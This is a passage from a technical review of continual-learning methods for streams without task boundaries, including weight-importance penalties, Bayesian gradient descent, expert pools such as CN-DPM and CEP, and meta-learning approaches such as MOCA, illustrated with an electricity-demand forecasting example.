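The learner must save $\theta^*$ before it trains on B, compute $F$ from A's data alone, and start applying the penalty when B begins. Kirkpatrick and colleagues do this at each task switch.

A late alarm can corrupt both the saved weights and the importance values, and in the two-weight example the corrupted importance values do much more damage. After one step on B, the learner is at (0.2, 0.2). If it saves those weights but still computes $F$ from A's data, it ends at (0.2, 1.8), with a loss of only 0.02 on A. If it computes $F$ from the latest readings, which are B's, it protects both weights equally. With $\lambda = 1$ it then ends at (0.73, 0.73), with losses of 0.27 on A and 0.14 on B.

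### Updating importance as the stream runs

For more than two tasks, Huszár recommends a single penalty, centred on the latest saved weights, with the importance values of all past tasks added together. Separate penalties around each old solution would count the earliest data more than once. *Progress & Compress* (2018) adds an explicit forgetting mechanism to this online form of EWC. With a decay factor $\gamma$, the running importance is

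$$\bar F_t = \gamma \bar F_{t-1} + F_t$$

Every past task counts equally when $\gamma = 1$, and only the latest one counts when $\gamma = 0$. *Progress & Compress* still assumes a signal that marks when the data change, though not one that identifies the task.

A forecaster without that knowledge could update the importance values at fixed intervals, but the decay rate must then suit the time between recurrences, which is unknown. With hourly updates and $\gamma = 0.9$, A's importance would halve every seven hours and be negligible long before the factory reopened. A half-life of 1,000 hours requires $\gamma \approx 0.9993$.

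The saved weights $\theta^*$ pose a harder problem. If the learner resets them to its current weights after every step, the penalty's gradient is zero at the start of the next step, so the penalty has no effect on an ordinary gradient step. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of EWC that treats each example as a separate task. This version forgot severely, as did plain gradient descent.

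### Consolidating when the loss levels off

Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, use the loss to decide when to save the weights and update their importance. They build on memory-aware synapses, a method that measures how sensitive the network's output is to each weight:

$$\Omega_i = \frac1N \sum_{k=1}^N \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_\theta(x_k)}{\partial \theta_i} \right\rVert$$

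This formula uses no labels, so a perfect fit doesn't reduce the importance to zero. In the two-weight example, A's data give $\Omega = (1, 0)$, the same values as the exact Fisher.

The learner watches a short window of recent losses. When their mean and variance both fall below set thresholds, the loss has reached a plateau, so the learner saves its weights and updates $\Omega$. It looks for another plateau only after a peak, which is a window whose mean exceeds the previous plateau's mean by one standard deviation. It estimates $\Omega$ from a buffer of up to 100 high-loss examples, which it also replays, and averages the new estimate with all earlier ones.

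One experiment trained a network to tell actors apart, using six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory* in broadcast order. An annotator indicated only whether two consecutive face tracks showed the same person. Without importance weights, accuracy rose by 20% at first but declined after the third episode. With them, accuracy kept improving and eventually matched that of a network trained on the same data in a single shuffled pass. Training with several shuffled passes raised accuracy by only another 8%. On *Breaking Bad*, where lighting and scenery vary more, the network with importance weights was up to twice as accurate as the one without them.

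Aljundi and colleagues also trained a simulated drone to avoid collisions in four different corridors, one after another. The network learned from camera images to copy the steering of a simple controller that used a laser range finder. Protecting important weights reduced the network's tendency to forget earlier corridors while learning later ones. On a real wheeled robot in a small arena, the number of collisions fell faster with protection. But the method sometimes slowed adaptation, especially when the new data were more informative than the old.

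The plateau trigger suits abrupt shifts because it saves the weights before the shift, so a delay in detecting the shift does not affect the saved weights. Its thresholds can still fail because a noisy regime may never produce a loss low enough to count as a plateau. A shift to a regime that is easier to forecast produces no peak in the loss, so the learner never updates its importance values for that regime.

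### Bayesian gradient descent

Updating after every batch can work if importance changes the size of each step rather than weighting a penalty whose gradient starts at zero. Let $P_i$ be the accumulated importance of weight $i$, $g_i$ the new gradient, and $\Delta_i$ the change in the weight. Minimizing $g_i\Delta_i + \tfrac12 P_i \Delta_i^2$ gives the step $\Delta_i = -g_i/P_i$, so important weights move less.

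Bayesian gradient descent, which Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, works this way. Each weight has a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. For each batch, the method draws several networks with weights $\theta_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i\sigma_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard normal noise. If $\bar g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$, averaged over these networks, the two updates are

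$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i - \eta\,\sigma_i^2\,\bar g_i$$

$$\sigma_i \leftarrow \sigma_i\sqrt{1 + \left(\tfrac12 \sigma_i\, c_i\right)^2} - \tfrac12 \sigma_i^2\, c_i, \qquad c_i = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\!\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\varepsilon_i\right]$$

The first rule is gradient descent with a separate learning rate, $\eta\sigma_i^2$, for each weight. Uncertain weights move freely, while certain ones barely move.

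In the second rule, $c_i$ measures curvature. If the loss curves upward, its slope is larger when $\varepsilon_i$ is positive, so $c_i$ is positive. When $\sigma_i$ is small, $c_i$ is about $h_i\sigma_i$, where $h_i$ is the second derivative of the loss. The precision $1/\sigma_i^2$ then grows by roughly $h_i$ at each update, much as EWC adds up its importance values. Zero curvature leaves the uncertainty unchanged, and negative curvature increases it.

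Suppose both weights in the two-weight example start with a variance of 0.1, and $\eta = 1$. Ninety examples from A raise the precision of $w_1$ from 10 to about 100 and leave that of $w_2$ at 10. When B begins, $w_2$ moves ten times as fast as $w_1$. Examples from B then raise the precision of both weights, which narrows the difference in speed, but $w_1$ ends at only about 0.33. Without needing to detect the shift, the learner ends with a loss on A of about 0.06, compared with 0.5 under plain training.

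Zeno and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently in each task. It performed about as well as two methods that knew when tasks changed. A follow-up paper, *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates* (Zeno, Golan and colleagues, 2020), reports results for unknown task boundaries. Average accuracy was about 88% after ten tasks with abrupt switches, and about 94% with gradual transitions and a larger network.

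A second version in the follow-up also tracks correlations between weights in the same layer, which the diagonal approximation ignores. Its average accuracy fell by only about 2% over ten tasks with abrupt switches, and by less than 1% over ten with gradual switches. Each update takes much more computation, because it uses 2,500 sampled networks instead of 10 and needs four matrix decompositions per layer.

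### Preserving outputs and projecting gradients

Distillation preserves what the network computes instead of its individual weights. Learning without Forgetting, a method by Li and Hoiem, keeps an earlier copy of the network and penalizes differences between its outputs and those of the current network on new data. For a single shared output, the loss would be

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

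The learner must know when to copy the network, and the copy's outputs on the new inputs must reflect what the network learned from the old data. In the two-weight example they do not, because the copy from the end of A outputs 0 for B's input, whose target is 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights end at (0.5, 0.5), which solves neither task. Distillation on A's inputs would lead to (0, 2), but that requires stored examples, as in Dark Experience Replay, or generated ones.

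Gradient projection can protect old outputs too. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores gradients of the network's outputs on old examples and makes each new step perpendicular to them. In the two-weight example, it stores (1, 0), so only $w_2$ can change and training reaches (0, 2) exactly. The stored gradients can become outdated as the weights change. Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM), which uses the loss-gradient projection described earlier, avoids this by recomputing the old gradient from stored examples at every step.

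Both methods normally update their memory at task boundaries. *Clustering-based Domain-Incremental Learning* (Lamers, Vidal and colleagues, 2023) updates it after every batch instead. The learner assigns each new example or gradient to the nearest of a fixed number of clusters. When a cluster is full, the new item replaces the oldest one, and the learner recomputes the cluster's mean. Data from old tasks stay in memory if they occupy clusters that new data rarely enter.

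The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the tasks seen so far and over the course of training. In the class-split streams, each task has different classes but uses the same output labels. Only the method in the last column uses known task boundaries.

| Stream | Plain training | Bayesian gradient descent | Clustered OGD | Clustered A-GEM | A-GEM, boundaries known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
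| Digits, shuffled pixels | 84.2 | 88.3 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| Digits, rotated | 65.7 | 68.2 | 70.5 | 68.8 | 80.6 |
| Digits, class split | 80.4 | 79.0 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 95.2 |
| Clothing, rotated | 46.8 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 70.6 |
| Clothing, class split | 80.7 | 80.2 | 89.3 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, class split | 72.4 | 71.8 | 73.1 | 72.6 | 74.1 |

Clustering works well when the tasks' inputs look different, as with separate classes of clothing. It helps less with rotations, and Lamers and colleagues warn that a digit and its rotated version may fall into the same cluster. The electricity stream would be even harder to cluster by task. If the inputs are only the hour and temperature, readings from A and B land in the same clusters, and a thousand hours of B could displace most of the readings from A.

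### Rigidity and controlled forgetting

Over a long stream, a method that keeps adding importance can eventually learn little. Suppose $t$ past tasks each gave a weight the same importance, and a new task with the same curvature has its optimum at a different value. The weight moves only $1/(t+1)$ of the way to that value, or a tenth of the way after nine tasks. *NORACL* (2026) derives a similar power-law decline for EWC in a network of fixed size.

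The problem gets worse when A recurs, because the learner adds A's importance again each time, even if it has learned nothing new about A. Huszár proposes removing a dataset's old penalty before training on it again, but the learner must first recognize the dataset.

Bonnet and colleagues address rigidity with controlled forgetting. Their method, Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU), aims to remember only about the last $N$ batches. Its updates resemble those of Bayesian gradient descent, with an added pull towards the initial distribution, which has mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$:

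$$\Delta\mu = -\sigma^2\frac{\partial C}{\partial \mu} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N\sigma_0^2}(\mu_0 - \mu), \qquad \Delta\sigma = -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial C}{\partial \sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{2N\sigma_0^2}(\sigma_0^2 - \sigma^2)$$

Here $C$ is the average loss over the sampled networks. The first term in each rule adds evidence from the new batch, and the second slowly discards old evidence. Without the second term, the variance shrinks towards zero as $1/(ht)$, where $t$ is now the number of updates. With it, the variance settles at $1/(Nh + 1/\sigma_0^2)$, so the weight can always change.

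The test used 200 shuffled-pixel tasks and a small network with 50 hidden units. On the recent tasks within its memory window, MESU reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for online EWC, which was given the task boundaries. The diagonal method from Zeno and colleagues' follow-up, which has no mechanism for deliberate forgetting, became so rigid that its accuracy on new tasks stayed around 70%.

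Bonnet and colleagues also split each of 11 image tasks into 16 parts and cycled through the tasks repeatedly. EWC's accuracy dropped sharply compared with training on each task in a single block, while MESU's stayed high. However, the network had separate outputs for each task, so it did not need to infer which regime it was in.

Controlled forgetting restores the ability to learn by discarding old knowledge. MESU is designed to forget a regime that has been absent for much longer than the memory window. Bonnet and colleagues suggest adding a small replay buffer for cases where old data matter again.

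### How the family compares now

Weight protection still works best when the task is known. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) restricts its EWC tests to that setting because earlier work found poor results in other settings. It replaces the Fisher values with the running average of squared gradients that many optimizers already keep, and gets slightly better results on three benchmarks. Estimating importance during training then takes almost no extra computation, but the method still requires a choice of when to save the weights.

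When new classes keep arriving and the learner must choose among all of them, protecting weights is rarely enough. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) found that weight-protection methods shift nearly all the predicted probability to the newest classes, leaving accuracy on earlier tasks close to zero. Its own method also works without replay and substantially narrows the gap to replay methods. Experiments by Zeno and colleagues (2018) show that much of this failure can come from the output layer. When digits arrived two classes at a time, plain gradient descent, EWC and Bayesian gradient descent all scored about 20%. Updating only the outputs for classes in the current batch, which requires no switch signal, raised their scores to 53%, 38% and 46%, respectively.

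### When the regimes conflict

Protecting weights or outputs cannot resolve a direct conflict between regimes. In the one-weight example, EWC with $\lambda = 1$ reaches the same compromise as equal replay. The only available direction would change A's prediction, so OGD blocks every step, and the weight stays at 0 and the learner never learns B.

Bayesian gradient descent computes something close to a running average of all the targets. After 2,000 hours of A and 1,000 of B, the weight has reached only 0.67, a third of the way to B's target of 2. With controlled forgetting, using a 100-hour window and a wide initial distribution, the forecaster closes 63% of the gap to B's target within 100 hours. By the time the factory reopens, it has adapted almost completely to B and must relearn A.

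Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on ten Atari games that returned in random order. The agent inferred which game it was playing and used a small set of game-specific parameters in every layer, while EWC protected the shared weights. On a scale where 10 means at least human-level play in every game, plain training scored below 1, whereas the EWC agent learned to play several games. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved its score only modestly.

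## Keeping separate models for separate regimes

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent had a few parameters specific to each game. A learner can go further and keep a whole model for each regime. In the one-weight example, where no single weight fits both regimes, it would store one weight at 0 for A and another at 2 for B. The learner trains only the copy in use, so learning B cannot overwrite A. If it always uses the right copy, the loss is zero in both regimes.

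The learner now has to choose a copy at every step. Using A's weight in regime B gives a loss of 2, while the compromise weight of 1 gives a loss of 0.5 in either regime. Two copies therefore beat the compromise only if the learner picks the wrong one less than a quarter of the time. The learner must also decide when to add a new copy.

### CN-DPM

Standard mixture-of-experts models train a small network to choose the expert. On a changing stream, that network can itself forget how to recognize old regimes. Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, avoid this by giving each expert two parts. A classifier predicts the label, and a density model estimates how likely the input is under the data that the expert has learned. Their method, CN-DPM, computes a score for each existing expert $k$ and for a possible new one:

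$$s_k = N_k\; p(y|x;\phi_k^D)\; p(x;\phi_k^G), \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \alpha\; p(y|x;\phi_0^D)\; p(x;\phi_0^G)$$

Here $\phi_k^D$ and $\phi_k^G$ are the weights of the classifier and the density model, $N_k$ is the number of examples the expert has received, and $\phi_0$ is a set of random initial weights. The constant $\alpha$ controls how readily the method creates experts. The rule comes from the Dirichlet process, a probability model for sorting data into an unknown number of clusters. Training on each example goes as follows:

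1. Compute all the scores.
2. If an existing expert has the highest score, train the existing experts on the example, each in proportion to its share of their total score.
3. If the new expert has the highest score, put the example in a short-term memory, which held 500 or 1,000 examples in the main experiments.
4. When that memory is full, pause the stream, train a new expert on its contents until convergence, and empty it.

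Suppose expert A has received 2,000 electricity readings and expert B 1,000, and $\alpha = 10$. The density of the current hour and temperature is 0.5 under both experts and 0.1 under an untrained expert. The likelihoods of the demand readings are made up.

| | Expert A | Expert B | New expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading: likelihood of demand | 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| First reading: score | 2 | 150 | 0.05 |
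| Second reading: likelihood of demand | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.05 |
| Second reading: score | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Expert B gets about 99% of the update from the first reading. The second reading fits neither expert, perhaps because another factory has opened, so it goes into the short-term memory. If A had received 10,000 readings, its score would have been 0.10 and the second reading would have gone mostly to A. A long regime therefore makes the learner slower to detect a new one.

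The short-term memory prevents an expert from starting with a single example, but it takes time to fill. With 500 slots, the electricity forecaster would have no expert for B until hour 2,500 at the earliest, halfway through the regime. If a regime ends before the memory is full, its readings stay there and mix with those of the next new regime, although CN-DPM assumes that everything in the memory belongs to one expert.

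When it makes a prediction, CN-DPM does not yet have the label, so it weights the experts by their counts and input densities alone:

$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_k p(y|x;\phi_k^D)\, \frac{N_k\, p(x;\phi_k^G)}{\sum_j N_j\, p(x;\phi_j^G)}$$

This fails when regimes differ only in their targets. If the electricity forecaster's inputs are the hour and the temperature, and the weather is similar in both regimes, the two densities are equal. After 2,000 hours of A and 1,000 of B, the experts get weights of 2/3 and 1/3 whether the factory is open or closed. Training has separated the regimes, but the inputs don't indicate which one is current. Adding the last 24 readings to the input would help.

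The 2020 results, in percent accuracy after one pass through the data, are now mainly of historical interest:

| Stream | Plain training | Reservoir replay | CN-DPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 tasks | 19.4 | 85.7 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 18.1 | 44.0 | 45.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 2.4 | 10.0 | 20.1 |

The experts hardly forgot anything. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy with the right expert was 55.4% just after each task and 55.2% at the end of the stream. But the density models identified the right expert only 31% of the time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the right expert was 88.2%, and the density models identified it 48% of the time.

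Lee and colleagues also repeated each sequence of tasks ten times, so that every task recurred. On CIFAR-10, replay gained more from the repetition than CN-DPM did and overtook it, 51.4% to 47.1%, but CN-DPM stayed ahead on the other two streams. CN-DPM's size did not change on the CIFAR streams, so it was reusing its experts. On the digit stream it grew by 18%, which suggests it created at least one duplicate expert.

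They had set $\alpha$ to produce as many experts as there were tasks in the classification streams, a number that a task-agnostic learner would not know. On the digits, having too few experts reduced accuracy far more than having too many. A much lower $\alpha$ produced 3.2 experts on average and an accuracy of 54.0%, while a much higher one produced 14.4 experts and 93.5%, with nearly three times as many parameters as the chosen setting.

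*Learning an Evolved Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (Ye and Bors, 2022) presents a method that adds an expert when the data in a buffer differ enough from what every stored expert has learned. The method outperformed CN-DPM on CIFAR-10, reaching 58.8% accuracy, but part of that lead may come from its larger classifiers. Its accuracy on digits stopped improving beyond a certain number of experts.

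### Switching experts when the loss rises

A simpler way to choose an expert during training is to watch its loss. *TAME*, by Zhu, Majzoubi and colleagues, trains one expert at a time and keeps a running average of its loss, with a weight of 0.2 on the newest batch. If this average rises more than three standard deviations above the mean of a 100-batch window, TAME checks the other experts. It switches to the first one whose own smoothed loss is below its threshold, and creates a new expert if none qualifies. When digit tasks returned later in a stream, TAME switched back to the experts it already had.

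Because the loss depends on the targets, TAME can separate the factory-open and factory-closed regimes during training. It can create an expert without first filling a short-term memory, but the active expert becomes contaminated because it keeps training on new data until the alarm.

At test time, TAME has no labels from which to compute losses, so it uses a selector network to choose an expert. The network is trained on a random sample of stored inputs, each labeled with the expert in use at the time. On CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, the selector chose the right expert about 62% of the time, or 79% when each task contained similar classes. Like CN-DPM's density models, it uses only the input, so it can't distinguish tasks that have the same inputs but different labels.

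TAME scored 62.4% on that stream, about three times CN-DPM's result, but the comparison is unfair because TAME made 200 passes over each task, while CN-DPM's main experiments used one.

Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts*, point out that checking stored models only after an alarm can miss a better model, because a stored model can become the best choice without the active one getting noticeably worse. Their method, SELeCT, scores every stored model at every observation, multiplying the likelihood of the recent data by a prior learned from past switches. It changes models only when a statistical test shows that another has been reliably better, so noise does not cause constant switching. Its choices matched the true regimes with precision and recall above 0.9. However, the computation at every step grows with the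 number of stored models.

### The Continuous Evolution Pool

Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Evolution Pool*, designed a pool for forecasters that may not store old data. Their method, CEP, identifies a regime by the mean and standard deviation of recent readings and stores a running summary of these two numbers with each forecaster. It makes each forecast in five steps:

1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the recent readings.
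2. Find the forecaster whose stored pair is closest.
3. If the recent mean is more than three stored standard deviations from the stored mean, copy that forecaster and use the copy for the new regime. This step applies only after a forecaster has handled 15 windows of data.
4. When the true values arrive, train only the forecaster that made the prediction. Skip the update if the true values themselves appear to come from a new regime, since training on them would contaminate the forecaster.
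5. Delete any forecaster that has been idle for more than 1.5 times as many steps as it has made forecasts.

The factory's closure lowers average demand, so the change could show up in these statistics. The window would have to cover whole days, or an ordinary night could look like a new regime. CEP would not detect a shift that moved the daily peak from morning to evening without changing the mean or the spread.

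The deletion rule favours regimes that have already lasted a long time. After 2,000 hourly forecasts, A's forecaster can stay idle for 3,000 hours, so it survives the 1,000 hours of B. But a forecaster that has served one three-month winter would be deleted after four and a half idle months, well before the next winter. Zhan and colleagues recommend a higher limit for annual patterns. Deletion barely improved accuracy in their tests, where average squared error was 0.762 with it and 0.765 without, so its main benefit is saving memory.

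They added CEP to seven forecasting architectures and tested each on one series from each of eight datasets. Squared error fell in 47 of the 56 combinations, with an average reduction of 3.5%. The largest reduction was 23.9%, for a temporal convolutional network (TCN) on exchange rates. On road traffic, CEP left the error unchanged for every architecture, and on weather it made the TCN 1.4% worse. CEP did not consistently improve forecasts one step ahead.

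Existing online methods did much worse in the same tests. On exchange rates, replay had an error of 2.91, compared with 0.41 for CEP. The plain TCN is a more informative comparison, with an error of 0.54. Most of the gap between replay and CEP therefore reflects how badly replay did in this setting, where the true values arrive only after the whole forecast period.

Zhan and colleagues also compared their nearest-forecaster rule with soft gating, which blends several experts and trains all of them at each step. Their rule had lower error on five of the eight datasets. Soft gating can gradually overwrite the experts for absent regimes, because it keeps training them on current data.

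The CEP paper argues theoretically that the method's regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps $T$. That rate leaves out the loss from choosing the wrong forecaster, which the paper bounds by $\epsilon T L_{\max}$, where $\epsilon$ is the probability of a wrong choice and $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss. The paper treats this term as negligible when regimes are well separated, but if $\epsilon$ stays above zero, the bound grows in proportion to $T$.

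### FSNet

FSNet keeps a single network and stores only small adjustments to it. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting*, give each layer an adapter, which turns a running average of the layer's recent gradients into two sets of multipliers. If $\theta$ holds the layer's weights and $h$ its output, the adjusted versions are

$$\tilde\theta = a \odot \theta, \qquad \tilde h = b \odot h$$

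where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. This lets the layer adapt faster than ordinary training of its weights would.

Each layer also has an associative memory with room for 32 sets of multipliers. FSNet compares a fast and a slow running average of the gradients, and uses the memory when their cosine similarity falls below $-\tau$, with $\tau$ around 0.7. At that point the latest data are pushing the weights in nearly the opposite direction from earlier data. FSNet retrieves the two stored sets that best match the current multipliers $u$, combines them into $\tilde u$, and updates

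$$u \leftarrow \tau u + (1-\tau)\,\tilde u$$

With $\tau = 0.7$, the retrieved adjustment makes up 30% of the result. FSNet then writes the current adjustment back to the matching places in memory.

This takes much less storage than keeping 32 networks, but it protects old knowledge less well. The shared weights continue to train, so an adjustment stored during A may no longer work with them when A returns.

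Pham and colleagues tested FSNet with and without the memory. On a synthetic stream with abrupt, recurring shifts, the memory reduced squared error from 1.390 to 1.299 for forecasts 24 steps ahead. For forecasts one step ahead, it reduced the error more, from 1.734 to 1.391. But both error measures reported without the memory are identical to those for a gradually changing stream, so one pair may be a copying error. On road traffic, the memory made little difference. The adapter seems to have contributed more, because removing it as well raised the 24-step error on the abrupt stream to 3.727.

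FSNet outperformed replay in its original tests, but Zhan and colleagues found that it did worse than a plain TCN on all eight of their datasets. They argue that earlier tests gave models some of the correct values before the models forecast them.

### Pools of prompts and adapters

With a large pretrained model, the learner can freeze the main network and give each regime its own adapter, as FiUni does. *CLARE* (2026) also adds adapters alongside the layers of a robot-control model and trains only the newest ones.

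Other methods use prompts, here meaning short sequences of trainable vectors that a transformer processes along with its input. Each prompt has a key, which is another trainable vector. The frozen model turns an image into a query vector, and the learner selects the prompt whose key is most similar to the query. It then trains that prompt and moves its key towards the query. Over time, similar images should share a prompt.

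In April 2026, Park, Lee and Lee reported in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* that this often does not happen. In two of the three task-free methods they examined, the choice of prompt had little to do with an image's class, and the third left some prompts almost unused. DualPrompt, which receives task labels during training, selected the right task's prompt less than half the time during testing.

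They then changed the selection rule in one method and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100, in percent:

| Prompts | Average over the stream | Final | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, chosen by similarity | 79.9 | 82.1 | 560,000 |
| 10, chosen at random | 79.8 | 81.9 | 553,000 |
| 1 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 138,000 |

The differences in accuracy are smaller than the variation between runs, so the selection rule had no clear benefit here. Park and colleagues then built SinglePrompt, which uses one prompt per layer and an improved output layer. Without stored images, it reached a final accuracy of 87.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.0% for MISA, the best earlier method. On ImageNet-R, SinglePrompt reached 58.9% and MISA 43.9%.

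Much of this performance comes from how the output layer is updated. SinglePrompt updates only the outputs for classes in the current batch, and without this restriction its final accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 51.8%. Zeno and colleagues had earlier found that the same technique helped with digit classification.

These results do not show that separate experts are unnecessary in general. Each image in these streams kept the same label, so one function could be correct throughout, which was not possible in the electricity stream.

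### Merging, pruning and sharing

Duplicate experts waste memory and divide the data for one regime among several models. To find duplicates, Lee and colleagues compute each expert's log-likelihood on the same set of examples. If the cosine similarity between two experts' lists of log-likelihoods exceeds a threshold, they delete the expert that has received fewer examples and add its count to the other's. With a threshold of 0.9, this reduced the number of experts from seven to five and accuracy on digits from 87.1% to 86.0%. The comparison requires suitable examples, including some from old regimes, and deleting an expert loses whatever it alone had learned.

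Other methods combine the experts' weights. *GLAM* (2025) merges adapters into groups as tasks arrive, and *Towards Adaptive Continual Model Merging via Manifold-Aware Expert Evolution* (2026) uses no data to decide whether to merge. But averaging the weights of experts for conflicting regimes can bring back the compromise that separate experts were meant to avoid.

It is easier to prevent an expert from training on two regimes, as CEP does by skipping updates, than to repair it afterward, because its weights don't record which data produced which change. Even moderate mixing can matter. In *Recall or Relearn?* (2026), moving the boundaries of stored contexts by 200 rows turned their benefit into a loss.

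The forecaster in *Dynamic TMoE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates regimes less strictly. When it detects a shift, it freezes the old experts and trains a new one on data from both before and after the shift. This may smooth the new expert's introduction, but it also mixes the regimes in that expert from the start.

Pools also need a size limit. *MILE* (2026) notes that storage can become prohibitive if a pool keeps growing, while a network of fixed size can run out of capacity. Dynamic TMoE removes an expert when its average routing weight stays below a threshold for several consecutive windows. Requiring several windows protects experts that are only briefly unused, but an expert for a long-absent regime would meet the removal criterion just as a redundant one would. Dynamic TMoE also changes its pool only during training, so it cannot create an expert for a regime that first appears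 after deployment.

Deleting weights within each expert also saves space. TAME removes 98% of them and then retrains the expert on stored examples. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 56.1% with 50 stored examples per expert and 64.4% with 1,000. On 20 shuffled-pixel digit tasks, it was 62.6% with 100 examples per expert and 87.3% with 6,000. The smaller models therefore require a replay buffer, which held up to 120,000 images for the digit tasks.

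Complete separation also means that each expert has to learn for itself what the regimes have in common. The daily rhythm of household demand, for instance, is the same whether the factory is open or closed. CEP creates a new forecaster by copying the nearest one, which transfers what that forecaster has already learned, but later improvements to one forecaster don't reach the others. CN-DPM lets new experts use the features of earlier ones and blocks the new experts' gradients from changing those features. On digits, this reduced the number of parameters by 38%, with accuracy of 93.2% compared with 93.3% for fully separate experts. However, deleting an early expert could then damage every later expert that uses its features.

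## Recalling a task by inferring it from recent data

A pool of experts stores one model per regime and must choose among them. A single network can do both jobs if it learns to infer the current regime from the last few labelled examples and adjust its predictions to match. For this approach, He et al. propose aiming for "faster remembering", which means quickly restoring good performance on an old task once a few examples show that it has returned. Most continual-learning methods instead try to stop performance on old tasks from ever falling.

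This aim suits the electricity forecaster. Nobody needs forecasts of factory-open demand while the factory is closed, so forgetting how to make them does harm only when the factory reopens. How much harm it does depends on how many bad forecasts follow. The approach also avoids the problem of hidden context, because predictions depend on recent examples as well as the current input.

### The What and How framework

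He et al. divide the learner into two parts. The "What" part infers a representation $c_t$ of the current task from a context $D_t$, a set of recent labeled examples. The "How" part turns $c_t$ into a predictor. In their experiments, the context is the previous batch. Adding the last 24 readings to the electricity forecaster's input is a basic version of the same idea, in which one network has to learn both parts.

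MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a method by Finn and colleagues for learning new tasks from a few examples, fits this framework. It represents the task by a full set of adapted weights. Starting from shared weights $\theta_0$, it takes one or a few gradient steps on the context:

$$\theta_t = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_0}, D_t)$$

The learner predicts with $\theta_t$. When the true target arrives, it computes the loss of $\theta_t$ and backpropagates it through the inner step to update $\theta_0$. Training therefore makes $\theta_0$ a good starting point for adaptation, though $\theta_0$ itself may predict poorly in every regime.

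In the one-weight example, where the target is 0 in A and 2 in B, let $\theta_0 = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Context from A moves the weight to 0.5, and context from B moves it to 1.5. The loss is 0.125 in either regime, a quarter of the loss at the compromise. Without noise, a step size of 1 would reach each target exactly, but with noisy readings it would also fit the noise in the context.

The shared weights $\theta_0$ can still forget, because a stream supplies one task at a time, whereas MAML normally trains on many at once. If $\theta_0$ trains on B alone, it drifts to 2, and half a step towards A then takes it only to 1, where the loss is 0.5. He and colleagues therefore protect the shared weights with Bayesian gradient descent, and call the combination MetaBGD.

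Their second method, MetaCoG, adapts a set of multipliers between 0 and 1, one for each weight. The inner steps change only these multipliers, which start from the same values every time. Bayesian gradient descent protects the weights themselves.

### Recovering old tasks in a few steps

The first experiment trained the learners on ten sine curves in sequence, with 1,000 batches per curve. Afterward, every learner fitted the last curve almost perfectly. MetaBGD and MetaCoG could also recover the third curve when given one batch from it and five gradient steps, while Adam and plain Bayesian gradient descent failed to do so in the same number of steps.

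In the test on digits with shuffled labels, ordinary learners scored at chance on the four old tasks, while the new methods recovered within five inner steps. He et al. then replayed the five tasks for ten batches each. The accuracy of MetaBGD and MetaCoG dropped sharply at every switch, because the context still came from the previous task, but it was almost perfect again one batch later. Adam and plain Bayesian gradient descent had to relearn each task from scratch.

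On the ten alphabets, the new methods did about as well with a single output layer as Bayesian gradient descent did with a separate layer for each alphabet.

Recovering after one batch still took 128 labelled examples. The electricity forecaster would need more than five days to collect that many hourly readings. In the sine and digit experiments, each task had also lasted 1,000 batches, which gave the shared weights plenty of time to learn it.

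### Averaging over possible starting points

A longer context gives a more accurate estimate of the task but stays out of date for longer after a shift. Harrison, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks*, avoid choosing one length. Their method, MOCA, keeps a probability $b_t(r)$ for every possible number of examples $r$ since the last shift, as Adams and MacKay's method does. For each $r$, it also keeps a summary $\eta[r]$ that a meta-learner has computed from the last $r$ examples. The prediction averages over all of them:

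$$p(y_t) = \sum_r b_t(r)\; p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x_t,\, \eta_{t-1}[r]\big)$$

When the label arrives, MOCA updates these probabilities in the same way and adds the new example to every summary. If the meta-learner also models the inputs, an unfamiliar input can shift the probabilities before MOCA makes its prediction. All these steps are differentiable, so gradient descent can train the meta-learner and the change detection together on a series with unmarked shifts.

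Harrison and colleagues compared MOCA with the same meta-learners using fixed windows of 5, 10 or 50 examples. On data that switched between sine curves, MOCA usually detected a change after one example and performed nearly as well as a version that was given the true boundaries. It also predicted the movements of professional basketball players better than the fixed windows did, and better than a recurrent network that received the whole history. In a test with coloured digits, it could often detect a switch before receiving any label, because six in seven switches changed the colour.

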